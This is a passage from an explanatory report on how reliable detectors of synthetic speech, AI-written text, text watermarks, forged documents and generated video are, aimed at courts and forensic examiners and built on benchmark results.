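The early editions used studio recordings of about 100 speakers. In the 2019 and 2021 data, genuine clips tended to have longer silences at the start and end than fake ones, so a detector could use this difference without analysing any speech. King reports that almost all the deepfake detectors entered in 2021 relied on traces in the non-speech parts. A detector trained on such data might misjudge a genuine voicemail because somebody had trimmed the silence from it.

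The organisers became less positive about the 2021 results over time. Yamagishi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *ASVspoof 2021*, called the results "extremely encouraging", given that the teams had received no training data matched to the test. The fuller analysis a year later, also titled *ASVspoof 2021* (2022), found that detectors had some resilience to compression but did not generalise across recordings from different sources.

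*Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes ASVspoof 5 as the latest edition of the ASVspoof challenge. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) explains how the organisers made it harder. They took genuine speech from volunteers who had recorded audiobooks on their own equipment. One group of contributors built speech generators, and the organisers trained stand-in detectors on the output. A second group then tuned its own generators against those detectors. The main test had 138,688 genuine clips and 542,086 fake ones, and the fakes were made with 16 kinds of attack that were absent from the training data. Seven of the attacks included filters designed to mislead a detector or a speaker-recognition system. The organisers also removed the silence at both ends of each clip.

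| System | Training data | EER |
|---|---|---|
| RawNet2, supplied for comparison | Challenge data only | 36.04% |
| AASIST, supplied for comparison | Challenge data only | 29.12% |
| Best entry | Challenge data only | 8.61% |
| Best entry | Outside data and pretrained models allowed | 2.59% |

An older generator was sometimes harder to detect than newer ones. MaryTTS, an old system that joins pieces of recorded human speech, was the hardest attack to detect for teams restricted to the challenge data. For teams using pretrained models, it was one of the easiest, and YourTTS, a voice-cloning system, was the hardest.

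Commercial detectors have since achieved EERs well below 2.59%. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) cites EERs between 0.38% and 0.79% for four competitors on ASVspoof 5 and reports one below 0.15% for its own product. However, the test clips are now public, and King warns that public data easily ends up in the training sets of large models. All the genuine speech in the test comes from people reading books aloud, which is quite unlike an argument on the phone.

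### Unseen generators and recordings from the internet

Müller and colleagues were among the first to test speech detectors on fakes from outside the laboratory. Their In-the-Wild dataset contains 20.7 hours of genuine speech and 17.2 hours of fakes, featuring 58 politicians and celebrities. They took the fakes from clips openly presented as deepfakes, such as Donald Trump reading *Star Wars*, and matched them with genuine recordings of similar style and background noise.

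"Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?" reports on 12 detectors trained on part of the ASVspoof 2019 data. RawGAT-ST, the best on that challenge's own test, had an equal error rate (EER) of 1.2% there and 37.2% on the In-the-Wild dataset. The lowest EER on In-the-Wild was 33.9%. Many detectors had EERs above 50% on it, which means they tended to rate the fakes as more genuine than the real recordings. Adding the rest of the ASVspoof 2019 data to the training set made almost no difference.

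Pretrained speech models improved detection. In *A robust audio deepfake detection system via multi-view feature* (2024), features from one such model, HuBERT, lowered the equal error rate (EER) to 27.5%, while every detector with hand-designed features stayed above 50%. Wang and colleagues later invited the five teams that had done best on ASVspoof 5 using outside data to run their systems, unchanged, on samples from older collections, and four teams accepted.

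| Test set | Lowest EER of the four | Highest EER of the four |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4% | 12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3% | 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone and internet calls | 13.1% | 25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, compressed files | 10.6% | 14.9% |
| In-the-Wild | 6.9% | 14.7% |

These systems were less reliable at detecting old fakes than the new ones they had been designed to detect. Their reliability depends on how closely the disputed recording resembles the training data, which is unknown for an anonymous voicemail.

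More varied training data does not reliably solve the problem. When Wang and colleagues trained a wav2vec 2.0 detector on the ASVspoof 5 data instead of the 2019 data, its EER on In-the-Wild fell from 10.7% to 2.5%. But *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) added ASVspoof 5 data to a larger training set and got worse results on In-the-Wild. Wang and colleagues also tested on Codecfake, a collection of fakes made with neural codecs, the technology behind the newest speech generators. They tried seven combinations of training data, and the EER never fell below 21%.

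*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) reports that a detector combining XLS-R with AASIST had an equal error rate of 0.83% on known generators but did worse on eight recent text-to-speech systems that it had not encountered. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) reports that neither the usual test collections nor Deepfake-Eval-2024, a set of fakes that had circulated online, contained any of the generator designs released in 2024 and 2025. Detectors have also had little testing on emotional speech, such as whispering or laughter, even though disputed threats and pleas for help are seldom calm.

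*RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on speech from newer generators. The final test had 102,726 clips, with fakes from ten text-to-speech systems, including products from ElevenLabs and OpenAI. The organisers altered the clips with random combinations of compression, echo, music and other changes. The best team had an EER of 5.1%. A public detector that combines wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST, trained on ASVspoof 2019 data, had an EER of 42.6% on the same clips, not far from guessing. A court can therefore infer very little about a detector's accuracy from the name of its architecture.

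### Telephone lines, noise, short clips and other languages

A traditional telephone line carries frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 hertz, so it removes any traces of synthesis above that range. In ASVspoof 5, narrowband telephone codecs caused more errors than codecs that keep higher frequencies, and the neural codec EnCodec caused the most. One entry, described in *ASASVIcomtech* (2024), had an equal error rate (EER) of 1.17% on uncompressed speech but did much worse on narrowband Speex and on files compressed with MP3 and then EnCodec.

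For stronger detectors, the method used to generate the speech can affect accuracy more than compression or transmission. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports EERs from 2.88% to 4.48% across ASVspoof 5's compression conditions, but from 0.48% to 7.74% across its attacks. In the table of older collections, the 2019 and 2021 editions drew on the same studio recordings, and the four systems did about as badly on the 2019 clips as on the 2021 clips sent through telephone and internet networks, so transmission seems to explain little of their difficulty with the older material.

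The effect of background noise is harder to isolate. Luong and colleagues mixed noise with many other changes and published only overall error rates. King describes how researchers defeated a detector that relied on digital silence. They added noise to the fake or filled its silent gaps with recorded room sound, which a forger could also do in any audio editor.

Short clips usually give a detector less evidence to use. Müller and colleagues compared complete recordings with four-second excerpts and found that the average equal error rate (EER) rose from 9.9% to 18.9% on ASVspoof 2019, and from 60.1% to 67.3% on In-the-Wild. The increase varied by detector, and RawPC, which reads the raw waveform, had an EER of about 3.1% on ASVspoof 2019 for both complete recordings and excerpts. A four-second recording can contain a threat, so an examiner should know how the tool performs on clips of the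 exhibit's length.

Language is another common mismatch, because every ASVspoof edition has used English. Wang and colleagues' seven training combinations gave EERs of 24% to 34% on one part of ADD 2022, a Mandarin challenge. Those fakes also had noise and music mixed in, so the errors cannot all be attributed to language. RADAR covered English, Singapore English, two varieties of Mandarin, Japanese and Vietnamese, and its best result shows that one system can handle several languages. But the organisers did not report error rates by language, and a low overall rate could hide many false positives among speakers of one of them.

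### A genuine recording with a few words replaced

Speech-editing software lets a user change a transcript and generates the new words in the speaker's voice. A user could change "I did not sign it" to "I did sign it" and leave the rest of an hour-long call untouched. Most of the error rates above do not apply to such a file, because they come from tests on clips that were either wholly genuine or wholly fake. Luong and colleagues built their practice set from a collection that includes partly faked speech, but used only its wholly fake clips.

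A detector can miss an edit because it analyzes only part of the recording. In the four-second tests by Müller and colleagues, the software picked a random excerpt from any longer recording. If a one-minute call contains a replaced word lasting half a second, a random four-second excerpt has about an 8% chance of including any part of that word. An excerpt that contains the whole word would still be seven-eighths genuine audio.

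Scoring each part of a call separately can reveal an edit that a single score for the whole call would hide, but it creates more chances for a false positive. A one-minute call has 15 four-second segments. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of genuine segments, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one segment in 54% of genuine calls. Averaging the 15 scores would hide the edit again, as averaging does with video frames.

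The ADD 2022 challenge included a separate task on partly fake speech, and later work has tried to locate the altered section. The location is more useful to a court than a score for the whole file, because the parties usually disagree about particular words. An examiner can then listen to the marked passage, check for a break in the background sound, and compare the passage with any other copy of the recording.

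### Synthetic speech and speaker identity

Determining whether a voice is synthetic and determining whose voice it is require separate tests. In automatic speaker comparison, a network turns each of two recordings into a list of numbers that describes the voice, and the software measures how similar the lists are. The system that Wang and colleagues used in ASVspoof 5 had an equal error rate (EER) of about 5% when it compared real people, but its error rates were much higher with cloned voices. This is to be expected because some cloning systems take their description of the target's voice from speaker-recognition software, and so imitate the features that a comparison measures.

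The table shows what each test should report if it works perfectly.

| What happened | Test for synthetic speech | Speaker comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The named person spoke | Genuine | Same speaker |
| Somebody else spoke | Genuine | Different speaker |
| Somebody cloned the named person's voice | Synthetic | Same speaker |
| The named person used a clone of their own voice | Synthetic | Same speaker |
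| Somebody replaced a few words in a real recording | Partly synthetic | Same speaker |

A speaker comparison would probably have hurt the Maryland principal whose voice someone cloned. A test for synthetic speech could have supported his denial, but it could not have identified the forger. Researchers have begun to test whether two voice conversions were made from the same person's speech, which might eventually help link a fake to the person who spoke the original words.

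The named person may have sent a message even if a detector finds the speech in it synthetic. People with motor neurone disease use clones of their own voices to speak, and a witness might have typed every word of a synthetic voicemail. A finding of "genuine" does not rule out that an impressionist made the call or that somebody played back an old recording.

Some systems combine both tests, and ASVspoof 5 had a separate track for them. They accept a recording only if the speech is genuine and comes from the right speaker. This suits a bank, which only needs to decide whether to give a caller access. In court, a rejection based on a single combined score could mean either that the voice is a clone or that it belongs to another person, so the examiner should report the two results separately.

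## Detecting machine-written text and forged documents

A text message contains much less for a detector to measure than a voicemail or a photograph. It has no sensor noise, waveform or seam, and anyone can retype it exactly, so text detectors have to rely on the choice of words. Some measure how predictable the words are to a language model, and others are trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing. A third method looks for a watermark, a statistical pattern that the generator's developer built into its output.

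### Measuring how predictable a text is

A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and then picking one, usually a likely one. The same model can score a text that somebody else wrote. The software finds the probability that the model gave each token, takes the negative logarithm and averages the results:

log-perplexity = −(1/L) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L]

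where L is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability of the first. If the model gave the four tokens of a phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the log-perplexity is about 1.04. Lower values mean more predictable text, and machine writing tends to have lower values than human writing.

An unusual prompt can make this simple test fail. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 writing a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. A model that has not seen the prompt assigns a very low probability to "capybara" and "astrophysicist" appearing together. The passage scored well above the average for human writing, so the test would have classified it as human.

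*DetectGPT* (2023) proposed comparing a passage with slightly altered copies of itself. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023), which introduced a quicker variant, describes the original method as three steps. One model makes many small rewrites of the passage. A second model calculates the log probability of the original and of each rewrite. The software then compares them:

d = log p(original) − average log p(rewrites)

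A model's own text tends to sit near a local peak of probability, so most changes make it less probable and d, the average drop in log probability, is large. Changes to human writing have a less consistent effect. The method works best when the scoring model is the one that wrote the text, and an examiner with an anonymous letter does not know which model that would be. DetectGPT also misclassified the capybara passage.

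Binoculars, the detector that Hans and colleagues built, uses two closely related models. It calculates the log-perplexity of the text with one of them. It also calculates a cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's predictions are to the other at each point in the text, whatever word actually comes next. The score is the ratio of the two:

B = log-perplexity / log-cross-perplexity

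The denominator estimates how surprising a machine's own continuation would be in that context. An odd subject raises both numbers, so the ratio changes less. Binoculars treats any score below 0.901 as machine-written, so it correctly classified the capybara passage, which scored 0.73. Hans and colleagues report that Binoculars caught over 90% of texts from ChatGPT and other models of the time with a false-positive rate of 0.01%, or one human text in 10,000.

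A low score means a similar model could easily have produced the text. Standard contract clauses are predictable whoever types them, so a low score for a tenancy agreement is weak evidence of AI use. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites a related finding that, in academic writing, detectors were particularly likely to misjudge literature reviews, presumably because these are formal and formulaic.

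### Trained classifiers

Developers build trained text classifiers much as they build image and speech detectors. They take an existing language model and train it further on passages labelled as written by a human or a machine. RoBERTa, from 2019, is a common starting point. The open version of Pangram, a commercial detector, uses a newer one, Llama 3.2.

In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained RoBERTa separately on four collections and tested each version on all four. The table shows the share of machine-written texts each version detected when 1% of human-written texts were wrongly flagged.

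| Trained on | Tested on IntelLabs | Tested on MAGE | Tested on FAID | Tested on MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs (peer reviews) | 99.9% | 3.4% | 34.0% | 26.2% |
| MAGE (ten kinds of text) | 52.9% | 80.1% | 3.8% | 24.2% |
| FAID (academic writing) | 83.2% | 3.5% | 92.4% | 37.5% |
| MIRAGE (five kinds of text) | 89.1% | 11.9% | 4.2% | 78.4% |

A detector can have a high AUC despite these failures. The version trained on MIRAGE had an AUC of 0.920 on FAID but detected only 4.2% of the machine-written texts there.

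Detectors can also confidently mislabel human writing as machine-written when the kind of text is unfamiliar. Shen and colleagues trained a detector on nine of the ten kinds of text in MAGE, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this for each kind. Of 5,000 human-written texts, 60.4% received a score of 0.95 or more for being machine-written. Detectors can still work on new material, however. The version trained on all of MAGE caught an average of 89.6% of machine texts in an older collection of ChatGPT answers, again at a 1% false positive rate.

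Adapting the detector with ten human and ten machine examples of the new kind of text, and combining the result with the original detector, raised the average detection rate for machine-written text from 58.8% to 69.0%, at a 1% false positive rate. An examiner with a disputed business letter could do something similar with undisputed letters from the same office. These RoBERTa versions process only the first 512 tokens, roughly 400 words, so a false paragraph near the end of a long statement would not affect the score.

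### Commercial detectors and edited writing

RAID, a collection that Dugan and colleagues published in 2024, was an earlier standard test. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) calls it the largest and most challenging benchmark for text detectors, but notes that its machine texts come from comparatively old models. The 2026 study tested Pangram and another commercial detector, GPTZero, on 200 human texts from RAID, and neither made an error. Both also caught every text the researchers generated with three newer models. Even with no errors on 200 human texts, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 1.5%. RAID is also public, so a developer could have trained a detector on it.

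Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested the same two products on academic abstracts. The abstracts from 2013–15 are the most useful for measuring errors because no modern chatbot could have helped write them. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash polish each of the 306 abstracts and write a new one from the article alone. They then ran the AI versions through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to evade detectors.

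| Version of the 2013–15 abstracts | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Polished by AI | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| Written by AI from the article | 97.4% | 84.3% |
| AI versions after the humanizer | 1.5% | 4.0% |

On clean, unedited academic prose, a flag from either product is therefore substantial evidence that AI had some part in the wording, but it does not show how large a part. The polishing prompt asked for more than grammar corrections, which may explain why so many of the polished abstracts were flagged. When a writer had a motive to hide AI use, the absence of a flag is weak evidence that they did not use it, because using a humanizer takes no skill.

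The detectors flagged more of the recent originals than of the older ones. Among abstracts from 2023–25, Pangram flagged 2.1% in chemistry and 26.6% in theology. Karr and colleagues link the difference to style, since long and academic words went with higher scores. But neither detector flagged any of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013–15, so style alone is unlikely to explain the difference, and some of the recent authors probably used AI.

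Detectors that report a "mixed" category need extra care. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely labeled these essays "AI". Counting "mixed" labels and low-confidence results as well raised GPTZero's false-positive rate about tenfold, and counting "mixed" labels also sharply raised Pangram's. An expert who testifies that a detector "found AI" should say which label it gave. Results on Chinese text in *C-HAT-Bench* (2026) also support caution about mixed cases. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best detectors did fairly well on fully generated text and generally worse on text that a machine had rewritten or partly filled in.

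Text length affects how well nearly all of these tools work. Binoculars detects more machine text as passages get longer, and *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that most detectors have a recommended minimum length because they are unreliable below it. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, suggests at least 300 words, and few disputed text messages are close to that long.

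### Non-native writers

In 2023 Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly classified more than half of the essays as AI-generated, but were almost always right about essays by American eighth-graders, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). The essays that all seven misjudged had unusually low perplexity, meaning their words were easy to predict. A writer with a limited vocabulary tends to choose common words, which detectors based on predictability treat as a sign of machine writing. When the researchers had ChatGPT make the vocabulary sound more native, the detectors flagged fewer essays.

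Those detectors are old, and Turnitin later reported that its own tool showed a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. Turnitin was evaluating its own product, and even its results show a gap for short texts such as messages.

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) reports a much larger test, using 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers of English, each paired with a version corrected by a professional editor. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the texts. On manuscripts from 2018–22, which can be treated as human-written, false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on which of 13 public detectors was used.

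| Detector | Original manuscript wrongly flagged | Edited manuscript wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank (simple predictability) | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa classifier from 2019 | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

A human editor's corrections made some detectors more likely to flag text as machine-written and others less likely. The comparison has no manuscripts by native writers, so it does not directly measure bias against non-native writers. It also does not show how much AI text each detector would catch at these settings, and a detector can avoid false positives by flagging nothing. Binoculars can catch machine-written English, but Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that it caught only 15.1% of machine text in other languages.

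*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* raises a similar concern about autistic writers, though the evidence so far is anecdotal. When a detector's result is used against someone, the most relevant check is to run the detector on texts the person wrote before ChatGPT was released. If it flags those too, its result on the disputed text is very weak evidence that a machine wrote it.

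### Statistical watermarks

A watermark avoids this problem because it does not depend on what human writing looks like. In the scheme from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), before choosing each token, the language model uses the previous token to seed a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a favoured "green" list and a "red" list. The model then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. Anyone who knows the rule can later recreate the lists and count the green tokens without access to the model.

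Text written without the watermark should contain green tokens only at the rate expected by chance. The test measures how far the count exceeds that:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here G is the number of green tokens, T is the length of the text in tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The numerator is the surplus of green tokens over the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of G under chance alone.

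If γ = 0.5, a letter of 200 tokens would have about 100 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If 130 are green, z is 30 / 7.1, or about 4.2. A message of 20 tokens would have about 10 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.2, so if 13 are green, z is only about 1.3. Both texts are 65% green, but fewer than one in 50,000 unwatermarked texts of 200 tokens would have at least 130 green tokens, while about one in eight of 20 tokens would have at least 13. At a constant 65%, z for a text of T tokens is 0.3 × √T, so a text needs about 178 tokens for z to reach 4.

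Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a threshold of 4, which gives a false-positive rate of about 3 in 100,000, and detected 98.4% of watermarked 200-token texts. The calculation assumes that tokens are independent. If a pair of words such as "Barack Obama" is green, a human text that repeats the name many times will contain many green tokens without being watermarked, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend ignoring repeated pairs. Predictable text carries a weaker watermark because the generator has little choice of words.

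Watermarked text is now common. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method in which a secret key and the preceding few words determine the random choice between suitable next words. The arithmetic differs from that of the green-list test, but longer texts again give stronger evidence. As of December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks for 19 Claude models, including some released before the company began watermarking in August. Six of the older models may not watermark reliably if a developer has changed certain sampling settings.

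A litigant cannot readily run this test alone. Anthropic offers detection to selected organisations, and its examples include regulators, law enforcement and the media but not defence lawyers. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to determine without the key whether a Claude model was watermarked. A published test found no watermark in ten configurations, although Anthropic said the model was watermarked, and a redesigned test was inconclusive. If the prosecution offers a watermark result, the defence may therefore need access to the provider's detector to check it.

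According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), a positive watermark result cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and it does not identify the user. A translation by Claude carries the watermark throughout because Claude chose every word. If a witness wrote a truthful statement in Polish and had Claude translate it, the translation submitted to the court would be watermarked.

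### A forensic test of text watermarks

*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, July 2026) assessed three watermarking methods against a US digital forensics guide and the Daubert factors, which federal judges use to evaluate expert methods. The three were KGW, the green-list scheme above; Unigram, which uses a single green list throughout; and an open-source version of SynthID-Text. For each method, the researchers generated 30 watermarked texts of 50 tokens and had a small language model paraphrase them repeatedly. They discarded paraphrases that changed too little of the wording or too much of the meaning, which left 846.

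| | KGW | Unigram | SynthID-Text, open-source version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked texts missed before paraphrasing | 21 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Paraphrases of detected texts that lost the watermark | 100 of 100 | 41 of 41 | 58 of 59 |
| Unwatermarked controls wrongly flagged | 0 of 237 | 0 of 237 | 10 of 184 |
| Forensic readiness score | 37 of 60 | 40 of 60 | 35 of 60 |

The readiness score awards up to five points on each of 12 criteria, such as robustness, known error rate and documentation. To count as "conditionally" ready, a method needs at least 40 points, documented error rates and repeatable results, and its scores must rise after an attack in fewer than 20% of cases. Unigram qualified with exactly 40 points although it had missed 25 of its 30 texts. Tamim and Khan warn that a points system can give a useless method a passing score. They judged that all three methods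 met two of the five Daubert factors, testability and peer review, partly met general acceptance, and failed on known error rates and controlling standards.

The shortness of the texts explains much of the high miss rates. With γ = 0.5, a 50-token text needs 40 green tokens (80%) to reach a z of 4, whereas a 200-token text needs 129 (64.5%). The removal figures are also based on few originals, because all 100 KGW paraphrases came from the nine texts that the detector had caught. The open-source SynthID detector is not the system that Google or Anthropic runs, so its 5.4% false-positive rate should not be applied to theirs.

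The finding that paraphrasing weakens watermark detection has better support. Tamim and Khan cite WaterPark, an evaluation of ten watermarking methods, in which moderate paraphrasing cut detection of SynthID-Text from 99.8% to 49.8% and a single rewrite by ChatGPT cut detection to below 30% for every method. A court can give significant weight to a strong watermark in a long text if the detector's error rate is documented, but it should give almost no weight to the absence of a watermark.

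### When AI authorship is the wrong question

Suppose a father in a custody case offers screenshots of threats he says the mother sent him. If he wrote the threats himself, a perfect text detector would correctly classify them as human-written, and that result might persuade a careless judge that the messages were authentic.

It is also easy to mistake an authentic document for a forgery because it contains AI-written text. An employee may ask a chatbot to draft a resignation letter, then read, sign and send it. The letter is authentic because the employee adopted the words as their own. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that companies that use Claude only to tidy up a press release could leave an AI signature in it, though Anthropic says that light proofreading may leave too few marked words to detect. Visokay and colleagues estimate that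 about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Because AI use is so common, detecting it in a document is weak evidence of forgery.

AI authorship matters in some disputes. An expert must give their own opinion, a witness statement may have to be in the witness's own words, and 50 customer complaints are weaker evidence if one person generated them all. The parties must still agree on what counts as "AI text". *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) argues that detectors should be built and tested for a particular use, because detecting any AI involvement requires different settings from detecting mostly generated text. It found that even Pangram, a detector trained to avoid false positives, had a high false positive rate under some definitions of AI text.

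Most court disputes over messages and letters are about who sent them and whether anyone has changed them since. Evidence from outside the text is usually more useful than the text itself for deciding both questions.

### Screenshots, receipts and letters

Image detectors can help with a forged document if the forger altered or generated the document's image, but documents are harder to check than photographs. Changing £180 to £780 on a receipt alters a single digit, and the forger can match the font and the plain background. *ForensicHub* (2025) explains that such edits are small and leave few traces at their edges, so methods designed for faces and natural scenes usually do poorly. Some specialised detectors look for breaks in the grid of small blocks that JPEG compression leaves across an image, since a pasted digit may not line up with it. Others compare the texture of neighbouring characters.

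Researchers have only recently tested forgery detectors on AI-forged documents. *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (2026) cites two benchmarks from 2026 for AI-altered financial forms and AI-generated receipts, and *Beyond Natural Images* (2026) introduced a dataset of AI-generated document images. An expert who used a general image detector on a receipt should be able to show how well the detector performs on receipts.

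A screenshot of a conversation has no camera noise to examine, because software drew every pixel, whether or not the conversation is real. A forger may not need to edit the image. He can save a second phone's number under another person's name, send himself threats from that phone, and take a screenshot. The screenshot is then an unaltered image of what the screen displayed, so an image detector should find nothing wrong with it. Someone can also print a forged letter and photograph it with an ordinary phone, which produces a genuine photograph of a forged document.

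An examiner can detect the trick with the second phone by checking the original device. A messaging app typically stores each message in a database with its time, direction and the number or account at the other end. The name at the top of the screen is only a label from the phone's contact list. The examiner can see that the "mother" was an unfamiliar number, or that the database contains no such message. The real mother's phone is a useful comparison because the forger probably never had access to it. Neither device is conclusive, since people delete messages and a skilled person can edit a database. However, an edit may conflict with a backup or a linked computer.

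Account records come from a company with no stake in the case, but their content varies. A phone company can usually show that one number texted another at a certain time, but often no longer has the text of the message. The operator of an end-to-end encrypted app cannot read the messages and may hold only account details and some connection times. An email provider may still have the whole message. These records identify an account or a device, so a party can still argue that somebody else used their phone.

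The shop's sales record or the buyer's card statement can confirm the date and amount on a receipt. The supposed sender of a letter or invoice may have their own copy, and comparing the two will reveal a changed figure however well the forger matched the font.

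## Why detectors fail on new generators and processed files

A detector that scores almost perfectly on familiar data may do little better than guess on fakes from a newer generator or on recompressed files. The main cause is what the detector learned from its training files.

### What a detector learns from its training files

Training adjusts a detector until it separates fake files from genuine ones, and the detector can use any consistent difference between the two sets. If one generator made all the fakes, the easiest difference to learn may be the trace that its upsampling leaves in the frequency spectrum. The detector can then reach 99% accuracy without learning anything that fakes in general have in common. A fake from another generator lacks this trace, so the detector gives it a low fake score, as it would a real photograph.

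A detector may learn to separate genuine from generated pictures by differences that have nothing to do with AI. In GenImage, a widely used collection of about 2.7 million images, the genuine and generated pictures differ in their compression. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) describes the usual correction, which is to save every generated picture as a JPEG at quality 96 before testing. Without this step, a detector could score well by recognising the file format, then miss a fake saved in the same format as the genuine pictures. Detectors can also rely on recognising particular faces. *Media Intelligence Platform* (2026), which brings together 19 face-swap detectors, warns that a test is reliable only if the people in the test videos are absent from the training videos.

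A detector's average detection rate can hide its failure on new generators. Suppose a detector catches 99% of fakes from generator A, which its developer used for training, and 20% of fakes from generator B. On an equal mix it catches (99 + 20) / 2 = 59.5%. If 90% of the test fakes come from A, it catches 91.1%, and if 90% come from B, it catches only 27.9%. None of these averages gives the detection rate for a disputed clip, which is 99% or 20% depending on which generator made it, and there may be nobody in court who knows that.

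A detector's accuracy can vary widely from one generator to another. The detector in *AIGC Video Detection based on the fusion of spatial-frequency-optical flow multimodal features* (2026) was 97.0% accurate on one category of generated video, but only 36.6% accurate on clips that Stable Video Diffusion had animated from a still image, a kind of generation missing from its training data. An unfamiliar generator does not always cause such a large drop, as the detector was 86% accurate on another generator it had not encountered.

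### The first large tests

The Deepfake Detection Challenge, which Facebook ran with several partners in 2019 and 2020, was an early sign that detectors can fail on new videos. Entrants trained detectors on a large set of face-swapped videos of paid actors. Facebook reported that the best model on the public test set was about 83% accurate, while the best entry on a hidden test set was only about 65% accurate.

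The organisers controlled how most of those videos were produced. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead uses material that social media users and visitors to TrueMedia.org, a free detection site, flagged as suspicious during 2024. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. A team of seven traced original sources, labelled items real or fake, and left out those they could not settle.

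The researchers ran three open detectors for each medium, then trained them further on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest.

| Medium | Detector | AUC in earlier tests | AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | AUC after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Video | FTCN | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Video | StyleFlow | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Audio | AASIST | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
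| Audio | RawNet2 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Audio | P3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Image | UniFD | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Image | DistilDIRE | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Image | NPR | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

Chandra and colleagues report that AUC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, though the video figures in the table imply a smaller drop of about 41%. Most of the detectors performed close to chance.

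Commercial products did better. The researchers tested 22 models from seven companies, under contracts that kept individual results anonymous. The best video model was 78% accurate, the best image model 82% and the best audio model 89%. The audio figure may be too high, because the team labelled some recordings fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed. When the best image model flagged a picture as fake, it was right 99% of the time, but it missed 29% of the fakes. No product reached 90% accuracy. The researchers consider that a lower bound for trained analysts, because their own labellers disagreed on fewer than 10% of items.

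Before further training, the video detectors were 31% less accurate on videos in which only some of the faces were fake, and 17% less accurate when the forger had altered something other than a face. Both gaps remained large after further training. In voice recordings, background music raised the rate of missed fakes by 26%, even after further training.

### Video generators of 2025 and 2026

The generators in that collection are now old. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on nine newer ones, including Kling and Seedance 2.0. The researchers started with 1,830 genuine clips of wars, accidents, disasters and other public events. They made 16,056 fakes by giving each generator the first frame of a clip and a written description, from which it generated its own continuation. A forger could do the same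 with one frame from a real traffic camera. The researchers encoded all the clips in the same video format so that detectors could not use format differences to spot the fakes.

Seven detectors had scored AUCs from 0.676 to 0.986 in earlier public tests. On the new generators, their average AUC was between 0.439 and 0.573, depending on the generator. In 26 of the 63 pairings of detector and generator, the AUC was below 0.5, so the detector tended to rate the fakes as more genuine than the real clips. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of genuine clips, the detectors caught on average 2.8% to 7.5% of the fakes, compared with 5% if clips had been flagged at random.

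The best general-purpose multimodal model in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a balanced accuracy of 63.4%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of genuine items and the share of fakes classified correctly, so guessing gives 50%. Human reviewers recognised 68.6% of the fakes from open generators, but 52.9% of those from commercial ones and only 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0. The detectors also did poorly on the 633 fakes that fooled all five reviewers, with an average AUC of 0.475.

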